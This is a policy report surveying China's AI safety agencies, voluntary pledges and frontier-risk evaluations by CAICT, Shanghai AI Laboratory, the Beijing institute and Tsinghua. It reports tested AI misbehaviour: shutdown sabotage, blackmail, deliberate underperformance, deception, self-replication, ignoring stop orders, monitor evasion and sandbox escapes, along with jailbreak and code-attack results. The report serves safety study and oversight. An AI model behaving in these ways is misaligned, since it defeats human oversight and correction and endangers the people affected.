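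The CAC's main job is still to control information. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. The CAC's staff know how to find politically unacceptable answers, but that experience is little help in judging whether a model's advice would make a virus more transmissible. The CAC can ask CNCERT and emergency-response bodies connected with MIIT and the police for technical support, which should help more with cyberattacks than with biology or loss of control.

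The leadership has also taken work away from the CAC before. In 2023 it created the National Data Administration under the NDRC to promote the use of data, which took over some of the CAC's power over data. Sheehan attributes this to the CAC's focus on regulating data when the leaders wanted it put to use. They might also move work on frontier AI to another agency if they thought the CAC was too restrictive, or if they wanted an agency with more scientists.

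On the ownership test, the CAC has strong legal power over public services and excellent access to leaders. It has some access to models, mainly by asking them questions. Its technical skill is adequate for content and perhaps for cyberattacks. Its mandate covers AI services but does not mention catastrophic risk. These qualifications make it the agency most likely to take a dangerous public model offline, but they do not make it responsible for a model that a company is still testing internally. No published rule requires the company to tell the CAC that such a model exists.

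## Who sets tests and pledges for industry: the industry ministry's institutes

MIIT's institutes run some of China's best-documented safety tests of AI models. One of them, CAICT, also organised the voluntary pledges that most leading Chinese developers have signed. A company that breaks its pledge faces no formal penalty. The published tests mainly cover harmful content, false answers, data leaks and malicious code. They include little on loss of control and, as far as is known, nothing on biological weapons.

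### What MIIT itself can do

MIIT co-signs the CAC's main AI rules and leads the ethics reviews of AI research. In August 2026 its vice-minister Xin Guobin said several cities were putting the reviews into practice, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The nearly 200 standards in the headline cover the whole sector, and Xin did not say how many concern safety.

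Standards are the tool MIIT controls most directly. In December 2024 it set up its own AI standards committee, MIIT/TC1, with a working group on safety and governance. TC1 writes standards for the industries that MIIT supervises, while TC260 writes national standards under the CAC's guidance. Industry standards are normally only recommendations.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that the committee's draft plan of March 2025 included several standards relevant to frontier AI, including ones on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), risk classification and the safe use of agents. The committee expected to finish them in 2027 or 2028. TC260's draft plan of January 2025 addressed frontier risks more directly, proposing standards on loss of control and safety alignment.

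A standard that companies must follow may arrive sooner. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a national engineering research centre, reports that in July 2026 the national standards administration, SAC, ordered work on a mandatory national standard with basic safety requirements for AI agents. The digest describes it as the first of its kind in the world. But the order does not yet set any requirements, and the standard's title could equally cover permissions and data protection or agents that escape control.

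### What each institute does

Four bodies do most of MIIT's visible work on AI safety.

| Institute | Testing | Standards, certificates and pledges |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Runs a safety benchmark for large models and separate tests of coding models, AI phones and development platforms | Issues certificates to companies; leads an industry standard on managing AI risk; organises the company pledges |
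| China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) | No frontier tests publicly known | Drafts standards, including TC260's guidance |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | No frontier tests publicly known | Helped to launch the 2025 pledge |
| National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | Is building the benchmark announced in July 2026 | Helps to draft TC260's guidance |

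CAICT is by far the most active of the four on frontier models. It also keeps a database of AI vulnerabilities. Both CAICT and CCID are part of CnAISDA.

CESI's influence comes mostly through the documents it helps write. After TC260 published the first version of its Framework, CESI researchers wrote a commentary in which they called for standards to carry it out, such as safety requirements for generative AI services. CESI, the industrial security centre and MIIT's Fifth Electronics Research Institute all helped write TC260's draft guide on the safe use of AI, so at least three MIIT bodies were helping a committee under the CAC's guidance. MIIT and the CAC therefore overlap more in technical drafting than their separate committees suggest.

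### The benchmark announced in July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the industrial security centre began recruiting companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark for generative AI, as Richard Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. The centre argued that existing frameworks could not meet complex governance needs and that industry needed a standardised platform to help it comply with the rules.

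The benchmark will have six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The testers will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. They want to measure false outputs, data leaks and "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards.

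The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The national standard that companies use when they file a service with the CAC also lists 31 risks in five groups. The match is probably not a coincidence, since the centre wants to support compliance. If the lists are the same, the benchmark will mostly repeat the filing tests in a more standard form. That would help companies preparing to file, but it would add little on catastrophic risk, which the filing tests barely cover.

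The announced design does not mention weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or loss of control. "Value alignment" may be less relevant to frontier safety than it sounds, since Chinese tests often use the phrase to mean agreement with official values. The jailbreak tests are the most relevant part. They can show that a determined user can get past a model's refusals, but not whether the model could then help that user make a pathogen. On the public evidence, the benchmark falls well short of covering frontier risks, but the centre was still looking for partners in July and could add to the design.

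### How CAICT tests models

CAICT has been testing for longer, since it launched its AI Safety Benchmark with the AI Industry Alliance in April 2024. CAICT acts as secretariat for the alliance, a body of companies, universities and local governments. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) says that more than 30 organisations take part in the benchmark. It has over a million test items and more than 20 methods of attack, such as hiding a malicious instruction inside an ordinary request. The items cover legal and political red lines, data security and social ethics.

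The first version also had some questions about a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity, according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* in ChinAI, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations. The questions show an early interest in loss of control, but asking a model whether it wants power is a poor test of what it will do as an agent with access to real systems.

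CAICT's May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, which is when models state false things. All 15 models hallucinated in more than 10 per cent of cases, and CAICT put the rate above 30 per cent for models that handle images as well as text. Ding concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, but withdrew the criticism in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) after finding a separate and more serious set of tests on coding models.

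CAICT ran the coding tests in July 2025 on 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. Its dataset had over 15,000 items in nine programming languages and used 13 methods of attack. Testers built the items from real open-source code and then added malicious instructions. They looked at three tasks:

- When testers asked for code in ordinary language, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. In 9.5 per cent of outputs, the code could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of the more advanced attacks.
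- When testers gave the models existing code and asked for a malicious version, the models resisted 53.7 per cent of the time.
- When testers asked the models to explain code, the models made mistakes, but CAICT judged the potential for misuse to be lower.

CAICT rated one model as "controllable" risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk. It published the full results that November, and Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, then summarised them.

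These are the most relevant results to come out of MIIT's institutes. They quantify a recognised frontier risk, and the results are bad for three of China's leading developers. But writing attack code is only one step in breaking into a network, and the tests did not have a model carry out a whole attack. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and AI systems have since become far better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The two high ratings had no known consequence. Anyone could already download the models, and CAICT has no power to make a company withdraw one.

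CAICT's other findings are mostly about content. CAICT and Ant Group, the financial technology company, tested DeepSeek's R1 model and found sensitive material in 6 per cent of its reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content 200 per cent more often when testers tried to provoke it. It did not name that model, and Ding notes that most of CAICT's published results are anonymous. This makes it hard for a customer or another ministry to act on them.

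The 2026 tests followed a similar plan. Companies registered their products, and CAICT scheduled the tests for June and July and promised to issue certificates and publish the results afterwards. The list included coding models again, along with AI smartphones and the security of development platforms. One test measures to what extent an AI can write software on its own. If CAICT publishes the details, they could help readers judge AI's ability to do AI research.

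Taking part is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can stay away. CAICT also has close ties with the companies it assesses. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng et al., 2025), for example, presents a benchmark that Alibaba and CAICT researchers wrote together to check whether models answer short factual questions about safety correctly. Such cooperation is normal in AI research and gives CAICT access to good engineers, but it is a weaker basis for judging whether the same company's next model is too dangerous to release.

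### Why the tests say little about loss of control and weapons

CAICT knows the foreign research on frontier risks well. Its January 2026 report cites experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown in 7 of 100 runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs of one test. It also describes ways to catch a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of testing, such as disguising a test as routine work.

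CAICT has chosen other priorities for now. In the November 2025 report, it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control "medium-low" because it thought the risk was extremely serious but unlikely in the near term. That judgement looks out of date after OpenAI's agent and Kimi K3 both got around their test environments in the summer of 2026. A new ranking by the same method should put loss of control higher.

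The November report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks at all, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance. The January report notes that the probability of someone using AI for biochemical weapons is hard to calculate. It also mentions chemical and biological dangers when describing OpenAI's risk framework and a method from the evaluator Apollo Research for finding hidden abilities, but it gives no results from weapons tests by CAICT itself. CAICT may do some of this testing privately, or may leave it to laboratories with the right scientists. Its background is in telecommunications, and testing a model's knowledge of virology would require different staff.

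The second version of the benchmark, from 2025, has a "frontier" dimension alongside content, protection, applications and scenarios. No results from it are publicly known.

### The December 2024 commitments

On 24 December 2024 the China AI Industry Alliance launched its safety commitments with 17 companies. The signers listed in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) include Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, ByteDance's Volcano Engine, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent, Zhipu, 01.AI, SenseTime, iFlytek and the state-owned China Mobile. Moonshot was not among them. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed, according to CAICT.

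The alliance, which MIIT guides, was an industrial policy body before it had much to do with safety. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, describes it as a platform through which the state encourages cooperation and sometimes picks the companies that will receive subsidies. Large AI companies therefore have reasons to sign that are unrelated to catastrophic risk.

The signers made six promises:

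1. Appoint someone responsible for safety, set up a team, define "realistic" risk baselines and take suitable precautions when releasing open-source models.
2. Test models before releasing or updating them, including with red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses.
3. Protect training data and users' data.
4. Secure the software and hardware that models run on, and prepare for incidents.
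5. Tell the public what a model can do, where its limits are and what risks it carries.
6. Do research on frontier safety, including on "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and share the findings.

The second and sixth promises come closest to addressing frontier risk. Open-weight models most need testing before release, but the second promise directs tests of large models towards general reasoning and fields such as education, health care, finance and law. A signatory could keep this promise without testing whether its model helps someone make a nerve agent or carry out a cyberattack. The sixth promise mentions loss of control only as a subject for research, and does not commit a company to hold back a model if the results are alarming.

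*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) finds the Chinese text so similar to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, that the Seoul version probably inspired it. The main difference is that the Seoul signers also agreed to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to decide in advance what they would do if a model crossed one. Singer suggests that China left this out because the government wanted to show it would not overregulate AI while it was trying to revive the economy. Three Chinese companies had signed the Seoul commitments by early 2025, and *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that none had fulfilled them.

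### The July 2025 Framework and the disclosures

CAICT soon asked the signers to send details of their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, and pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety frameworks as examples. In July, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices on a public website, covering the structure of safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

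On 26 July 2025, CAICT and partners including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID presented a revised text in Shanghai, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) prints it in Chinese and English. The first five promises are almost unchanged. A seventh commits companies to international cooperation on safety and to public education.

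On a plain reading, the 2025 text covers misuse better than the 2024 one but loss of control worse, though CAICT presented it as stronger on frontier risk. The sixth promise now has companies assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and "prevent potential risks of their abuse in high-risk scenarios". That is broad enough to include biological weapons, and preventing a risk is a bigger promise than studying it. But the new text drops the words about uncontrollable elements in agents. The drafters have not explained the change, and it may only have been tidying.

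It is also unclear who is bound by the new version. AI Frontiers counts it as a second round of commitments and finds DeepSeek's absence conspicuous. However, the text presents the pledge as coming from CnAISDA's members, which are universities, laboratories and institutes, not model companies. IT Home's report lists no company signatories and says only that CAICT will work with the "signing companies" to implement the Framework. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that the company, which signed the 2024 commitments, has turned away from safety.

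The disclosures are progress, because outsiders can hold a company to the red-teaming it describes in public. But companies chose what to describe, and a description of a method is much less informative than a result. Companies still rarely publish results. They might argue that this is compatible with the pledge, which calls for openness about a model's abilities and risks but does not mention test scores.

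### What happens to a company that does not comply

A signer that published the weights of a powerful new model without red-teaming it first would break the second promise, but the commitments contain no fine, inspection or procedure for removing a signer. They put the companies under the oversight of "all stakeholders", which in practice means that CAICT can ask questions and others can complain. Concordia AI also found no binding enforcement. If the company also offered the model to the Chinese public, the CAC could act under its own rules, but the broken pledge would not be the legal ground.

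CAICT might not find out if a company broke its pledge. Its January 2026 report proposes sandbox tests and work with third parties to verify companies' disclosures, which implies that nobody does this systematically yet. No company is publicly known to have been removed as a signer.

Informal pressure could still influence companies. MIIT hands out projects, standards work and favourable attention, and a company that embarrassed its institutes might lose some of these. Others also now judge China partly by the pledges. The International AI Safety Report 2026 highlighted the 17 companies' commitments, according to China Daily. But this pressure works best on visible behaviour, such as signing pledges and disclosing information. It is much less effective when a company is deciding whether to delay a promising model that has done badly in an internal test.

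### Whether this amounts to responsibility for catastrophic risk

Industry practice in China often comes before law, which is the best reason to take this work seriously. In 2019 and 2020, alliance working groups led by CAICT officials wrote recommendations and a self-discipline pledge for industry. Singer regards them as the foundation for the later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The voluntary tests also go beyond what regulators demand. In an interview cited by ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. If officials decide to require such tests, they will probably start from methods that CAICT and the companies already use.

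The rules on algorithms and deepfakes also served the CAC's interest in controlling information, which makes them a less encouraging precedent. Nearly two years after the December 2024 commitments, no published rule has made the promise on frontier research legally binding. If the pattern did repeat, the CAC would probably get the enforcement power, and MIIT's institutes would supply the tests.

The objection is that MIIT's main task is industrial growth. In April 2026, it and the National Data Administration announced a campaign to bring AI models and data together by the end of the year in 20 industries and fields, including steel and petrochemicals (Huanqiu, *两部门发文实施2026年“模数共振”行动*, 2026). The model evaluations in the plan are of how well models perform in industry. Targets like these give the ministry a reason to prefer tests that help companies sell products over tests that might keep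 products off the market.

Growth and safety overlap in places. A steelworks will not buy an agent that leaks its data or damages a furnace, so MIIT has good commercial reasons to improve reliability and cybersecurity. The overlap is smaller for biological weapons, because the victims would be strangers and the customer may never notice the flaw. CAICT's tests to date fit this partial overlap better than the view that it ignores safety altogether.

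Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance, not as a research priority. This makes the choice between voluntary and binding tests more important, because such companies will do what a regulator checks and may do little more. Pledges are therefore weak, and a mandatory standard with a clear pass mark could work much better.

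MIIT and its institutes have a mandate for industry standards, some technical skill, and better working relations with developers than most of the government. But they are not assigned to prevent catastrophic harm or guaranteed access to unreleased models. CAICT is the right body to ask what companies have promised or how a Chinese coding model responds to a malicious request. It could also become the government's main tester for cyber risks without changing much of its current work. To be responsible for catastrophic risk, it would also need to test for weapons and loss-of-control risks, and someone with legal power would have to be required to act on the results.

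## Which state-sponsored laboratories test for dangerous capabilities

Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the broadest known tests of dangerous capabilities by a state-backed institution in China. Its researchers have examined whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, deceive evaluators or copy themselves. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has its own broad benchmark, while the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is better known for bringing experts together than for testing. None of the three can force a company to hand over or withdraw a model.

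### Who is behind the laboratories

*Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* lists both the Shanghai laboratory and BAAI as government-backed research institutions. The paper, from the American think tank IAPS, surveys Chinese bodies that do similar work to the US and UK AI safety institutes.

The Shanghai laboratory opened in July 2020 with the city government's support. Tang Xiaoou, who founded the AI company SenseTime, ran it until his death in 2023, and Zhou Bowen later took over. Its registered legal entity appears to be the Shanghai AI Innovation Center, one of the bodies that drafted TC260's guide on the safe use of AI. IAPS notes that the laboratory mainly aims to support China's AI industry and make technical breakthroughs, and that safety is not its stated focus. The laboratory also builds the Intern series of models, but neither of its two main risk reports covers any of them,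 so outsiders cannot see how it would judge its own products.

BAAI, which opened in 2018 with support from MOST and Beijing's city government, also develops advanced models. In March 2025 the US government put it on the Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers expects it to discourage such contact.

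Zeng Yi, a well-known AI ethics researcher, leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the institute's main benchmark. Of the paper's 21 authors, 20 list the institute as an affiliation, and 17 of those also list a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state research academy. The institute therefore seems to share most of its researchers with the academy.

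All three are research bodies, not government departments, so they cannot issue binding rules. A regulator may still commission some of their work. The acknowledgments in the newest Shanghai risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), mention colleagues and Concordia AI but no ministry or regulator. This is weak evidence that no regulator commissioned the report, because one that asked for sensitive tests would probably not want to be named.

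### How the Shanghai framework places a model in a zone

The laboratory published evaluation tools before it focused on catastrophic risk. Its OpenCompass platform is widely used to compare models, and its SALAD-Bench tests whether they will help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, among other things. In July 2025 it published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, an independent AI safety social enterprise. Unlike a benchmark, the framework provides a method for deciding what to do about a dangerous model.

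The method uses two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should tolerate, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model has become capable enough to contribute to such an outcome. The idea dates from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), by Zhou Bowen and three colleagues, which presents the yellow line as an addition to company policies such as Anthropic's. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, and those above it much stricter checks. The "45° law" is the principle that safety should improve as fast as capability, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph. It is a goal rather than a measurement, since safety and capability have no common unit.

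Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the report that first applied the method, sets out how it works:

1. The evaluators decide which outcome is unacceptable. This gives the red line.
2. They work out how a model could contribute to it, looking at the environment where people deploy the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that would make the harm possible.
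3. The threat scenarios from this analysis give the yellow line.
4. They test the model on tasks related to those scenarios.
5. They place it in a zone. A green model is suitable for routine use with continuous monitoring. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For a red model, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

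A power grid attack shows why the second step matters. The environment might be an agent with internet access, the threat source might be a criminal group, and the capability might be finding and combining software flaws. The same model would pose less risk if it had no tools and only a few vetted users.

Unlike TC260's risk grades, this method is based on what a model could help someone do, so it also works for a model without customers. But the reliability of the zones depends on the tests and the judgement behind them. A model may fail a test because it can't do the task, or because the evaluators haven't found the right way to get it to do so.

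### What the 2025 tests found

The laboratory tested 18 models in seven risk areas and finished on 10 July 2025. Eight of the models came from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the rest from Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. No model reached the red zone. Liu and colleagues published version 1.5 of the report, the latest known version, on 15 February 2026. The table compares the 2025 zones with the new tests in that version.

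| Risk area | Zone in July 2025 | New tests in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Green for all models | Ten models in 32 simulated environments |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow not ruled out for most models | None |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yellow for most | Ten models tried to change the opinions or votes of other AI systems |
| Deception and scheming | Green for most; some reasoning models yellow | Four open models trained on flawed data |
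| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Green for all | Agents that learn from their own memory, tools and online contacts |
| Self-replication | Green for most; some reasoning models yellow | A new scenario, but with the 2025 models |
| Collusion between agents | No zone | None |

The result for biological and chemical weapons is the most worrying. The laboratory tested whether models could find mistakes in laboratory procedures, what they knew about hazardous biology and chemistry, and whether they refused improper requests. It could not rule out the yellow zone for most models, and said it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment to reach a firmer conclusion. Version 1.5 did not revisit the question, even though the models had improved in the meantime.

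The deception tests looked for gaps between what a model appeared to know and what it told people. Liu and colleagues summarise the result as about 83 per cent giving way to dishonesty under pressure. In another test, models were told to score badly on purpose, and those that followed instructions well were also better at hiding their abilities. This affects every other result in the report, because a model that can underperform on request might also do so for other reasons.

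The laboratory also warned that safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion had gradually worsened in newer models. It did not assign a risk zone to collusion because collusion depends on how several agents interact, not only on what one model can do.

These tests brought Chinese evaluations closer to American and British ones. Chinese evaluators had previously paid little attention to strategic deception or to the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The laboratory also used Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark pointed to the similarity in the risks tested and the methods used. AI Frontiers still considered China's evaluation work far less mature than that of the United States and Britain.

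### What the February 2026 update added

Version 1.5 covers 13 models, though most tests used only some of them. Eight come from the Chinese developers Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, and the other five from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Liu and colleagues describe current risks as manageable, but they do not say which zone any model falls in, such as whether GPT-5.2 would now be yellow for cyberattacks.

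#### Cyberattacks

The laboratory more than doubled the size of its main cyber benchmark, so the new scores are not comparable with those from 2025. Agents tried to break into isolated copies of real software. In 17 of the 32 environments, they faced one machine with one known flaw. In seven, they faced several machines, usually including some safe ones. In five, they had to move from one compromised machine to the next. In the last three, a firewall protected the target. Agents had five attempts at each task.

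Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, 0.335 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280. Alibaba's Qwen3-max was the best Chinese model, with 0.190. Claude succeeded in 59 per cent of the simplest environments but only 37 per cent of those with several machines. No agent completed the longest attack, which required getting through two connected networks.

The report is inconsistent about the firewalls. According to the text, no model got past any of them, but the results table lists one success each for Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. If the text is right, the overall scores of all three are about 0.07 too high. Claude and GPT-5.2 would still come first and second, so the main finding would not change. But the discrepancy matters to defenders, who would want to know whether an AI agent can already get past an up-to-date firewall.

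The laboratory concluded that the threat of advanced autonomous cyberattacks was still low. This conclusion was reasonable for the models it tested, but OpenAI's escaped agent broke into Hugging Face five months later.

The update also tests a defence in which one AI system attacks a program and another repairs the flaws it finds. After five rounds, the defender stopped 90 per cent of attacks without breaking the program. When the agents cooperated instead, up to 60 per cent of the repairs disrupted the service. Companies could use this method without waiting for a regulator to require it.

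#### Persuasion and deception

All ten models in the persuasion tests shifted another AI system's opinion in the intended direction in 82 to 99 per cent of conversations and got it to change its vote in 65 to 94 per cent. These figures probably overstate how well the models would persuade people, because chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. In 2025 the laboratory tested models on human participants, using nine controversial topics, but the update does not repeat that experiment with the newer models.

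The deception experiment examined how a developer can make a model dishonest by accident. The researchers trained four open models on ordinary instructions mixed with a small share of wrong medical answers. When 1 per cent of the data was wrong, dishonesty on a general test rose by roughly 30 percentage points in one Alibaba model and 24 in a ByteDance model. Cleaning the data reduced the dishonesty but did not eliminate it. TC260's filing standard allows up to 4 per cent of the hand-checked sample of training data to be unacceptable. The two figures measure different things, but the comparison suggests that a limit suited to offensive content may be too high for other kinds of bad data.

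#### Agents that change as they work

Under the heading of uncontrolled AI research and development, the researchers tested agents that store successful actions and reuse them later. An agent might learn that customers give good ratings when it offers refunds, then start offering refunds nobody has authorised. With this kind of memory, GPT-5.2 acted unsafely in all the sales and customer service cases, up from 40 per cent in sales and zero in customer service. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not act unsafely in any of the cases. But the test had only 40 cases across four fields, so one case could move a field's result by about ten percentage points, and another AI model judged the answers.

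In a larger test of 371 cases, agents searched for software online and found packages containing malicious code. Depending on the model, they used the code in 82 to 95 per cent of cases. A simple safety reminder reduced the rate to about 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but left it at 89 per cent for a ByteDance model. This difference is a good reason to test each model separately.

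Results were better on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some agents had rewritten their own instructions after 48 hours. When the researchers gave one agent's new instructions to four models, the models fell for the same number of malicious prompts or fewer. Moltbook had many posts about security, though, and another online community might have the opposite effect.

These tests are useful, but none measures how much AI research a model can do by itself. A model that could improve its successors with little human help would be a much bigger concern than a careless sales agent.

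#### Self-replication

The self-replication test used the 2025 models in 21 configurations. Each agent had to keep an online service running in a closed environment while an automatic process kept shutting parts of it down. Only seven of the 21 ever did this by setting up a separate copy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70 per cent of attempts, and DeepSeek-V3 in 50 per cent. Several others made far more copies than they needed.

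The agents had instructions to keep the service available, so the experiment shows what they could do when they had a reason to copy themselves, but not that they would do so against their operators' wishes. The result is still useful because a developer could give an agent a similar instruction without realising that it might copy itself.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have brought out the models' full abilities and that a determined attacker might try harder. In some areas they rely on test scores because they lack studies of how much a model helps a real person. The models are also now old, since the laboratory stopped adding new ones on 31 January 2026, months before Kimi K3 got around the UK institute's sandbox.

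### The Beijing institutions

#### The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance

Zeng Yi's institute published its benchmark in the same month as the Shanghai update. Tong and colleagues list the Shanghai tests among earlier work that they consider valuable but too narrow, too focused on known hazards and too dependent on existing data. Their benchmark covers 94 kinds of risk under 20 headings. Seven of these are for basic safety, such as harmful content and whether people can interrupt an agent. Five are for newer or wider risks, and eight are for particular sectors, such as health care and finance.

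One of the 20 headings is catastrophic and existential risk, which covers loss of control, self-replication and power-seeking. Biology and chemistry come under a separate heading on AI in science. The researchers tested 22 models with ordinary prompts and with five methods of getting around safeguards.

Almost all the models did well on basic safety and in the sector tests, and worse on agents, science, robots, social manipulation and existential risk. Some kept pursuing a goal after humans told them to stop. Some revealed restricted scientific knowledge when asked ordinary research questions. Tong and colleagues think developers have trained models to avoid obviously forbidden words without teaching them to understand the consequences of their actions. The CAC's filing tests have a similar weakness, because they also concentrate on forbidden content.

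Claude models ranked safest overall among the 18 models, with the DeepSeek and GPT models close behind. A DeepSeek version tuned for long reasoning was more vulnerable than the standard version. Meta's Llama models looked safe until the testers tried to get around the safeguards, which raised the models' failure rate at least severalfold. A filing test that uses only straightforward questions could likewise rate a vulnerable model as safe.

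The benchmark covers more subjects than the Shanghai tests, but its overall result is less useful for deciding what to do. A ranking shows which models are safer than others, but even the top model might be too dangerous to release. The Shanghai zones at least indicate when to add safeguards or stop. Averaging over 20 headings can also let good behaviour in education or finance hide a serious failure elsewhere, such as helping someone produce a pathogen.

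In November 2026, Zeng also took the case for stricter testing to a more official audience, co-leading *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* for the World Internet Conference, an organisation that grew out of a conference the CAC helped to run. The report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the possible harm is widespread and difficult to reverse. It also recommends that developers set thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut the system down. These recommendations go well beyond the current filing rules. Experts from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed, but the report describes its conclusions as scholarly and not as any institution's position, so none of these companies has promised to follow the advice.

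#### BAAI

BAAI plays a smaller role in this field than its technical reputation might suggest. IAPS found some technical work there on extreme risks, but judged that BAAI's most important contribution was probably international cooperation. Senior figures such as Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang have spoken publicly about extreme risks. BAAI has also held safety forums at its annual conference and helped organise the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings.

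BAAI also runs FlagEval, a platform that compares models mainly on general ability. The academy has the engineers and computing power to do serious frontier testing, and may do more of it than is widely known. Judging by the current record, the Shanghai laboratory and Zeng's institute are better places to look for results on weapons or loss of control.

### A loss-of-control score from Tsinghua

In November 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University, a public university, published another evaluation, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026). They wanted to predict whether a model might escape control. Most of them are also affiliated with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

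They divide the risk into three factors: a motive that conflicts with what people want (M), the capability to do harm (C), and the ability to evade monitoring (E). They measure these with 29 tasks and multiply the results:

Loss-of-control score = M × C × E

Because the factors are multiplied, a model needs all three to get a high score. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model with 0.8 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.1 for evasion would score 0.064. A model with 0.5 for each would score 0.125, about twice as much, although it is less capable. The first model's low score makes sense if monitoring works and someone acts on the alarm, but it could be too reassuring if a very capable model can do irreversible harm before anyone reads the log.

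The researchers then ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases in which an agent had a harmful goal and a reason to hide it. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the goal and another AI model, GPT-4.1, did not detect this when checking the record afterwards. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 is a perfect match). The correlation was 0.57 in individual scenarios, so the score is much better for comparing models overall than for predicting what one will do in a particular situation.

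GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, mainly because it was better at evading the monitor. Alibaba's Qwen models had stronger harmful motives when they used extended reasoning. A regulator that tested only for capability would miss both differences.

The strong correlation calls for some caution because the sample of 13 models is small, and the researchers built the simulated cases from the same 13 kinds of behaviour that they used to calculate the score. An independent team would need to test the method on new models and unfamiliar situations. Still, the study is one of the most direct Chinese attempts to measure loss of control, and it fills a gap in CAICT's published tests.

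### What the laboratories cannot do

No known rule gives these laboratories a right to examine a model before its release. Liu and colleagues chose 13 models that were already available, including seven open models that anyone could download. If one of those seven had reached the red zone, it would effectively have been too late to stop its deployment. A developer could volunteer earlier access, but it could also refuse, limit the tests or withhold its strongest internal model.

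They also cannot block a release or order a company to add safeguards, so a "red" result is in practice only advice. The laboratory could publish its findings, warn the developer or take the evidence to an agency with legal power. For a public service in China, that would usually be the CAC, which would have to decide whether it trusted the result and whether its rules allowed it to act. The laboratories have even less influence over foreign developers, whose models make up a large part of what the laboratories test.

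Publishing results can still put pressure on a company, especially if its model looks worse than a competitor's. The Shanghai laboratory names the models it tests, which makes its results more useful than CAICT's mostly anonymous ones. But it also exists to support the AI industry and may be reluctant to embarrass companies whose cooperation it needs. A legal duty to report dangerous results would make this conflict of interest less important.

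### Whether the results reach regulators

The public record shows some links between the laboratories and official standards, but no clear case of a frontier test result changing a rule or a filing decision. The filing standard came out in April 2025, three months before the Shanghai framework, so it could not have used test results from that framework. IAPS found that the first draft of the standard left out the long-term risks in TC260's earlier technical document, so officials knew about these risks but did not require companies to test for them.

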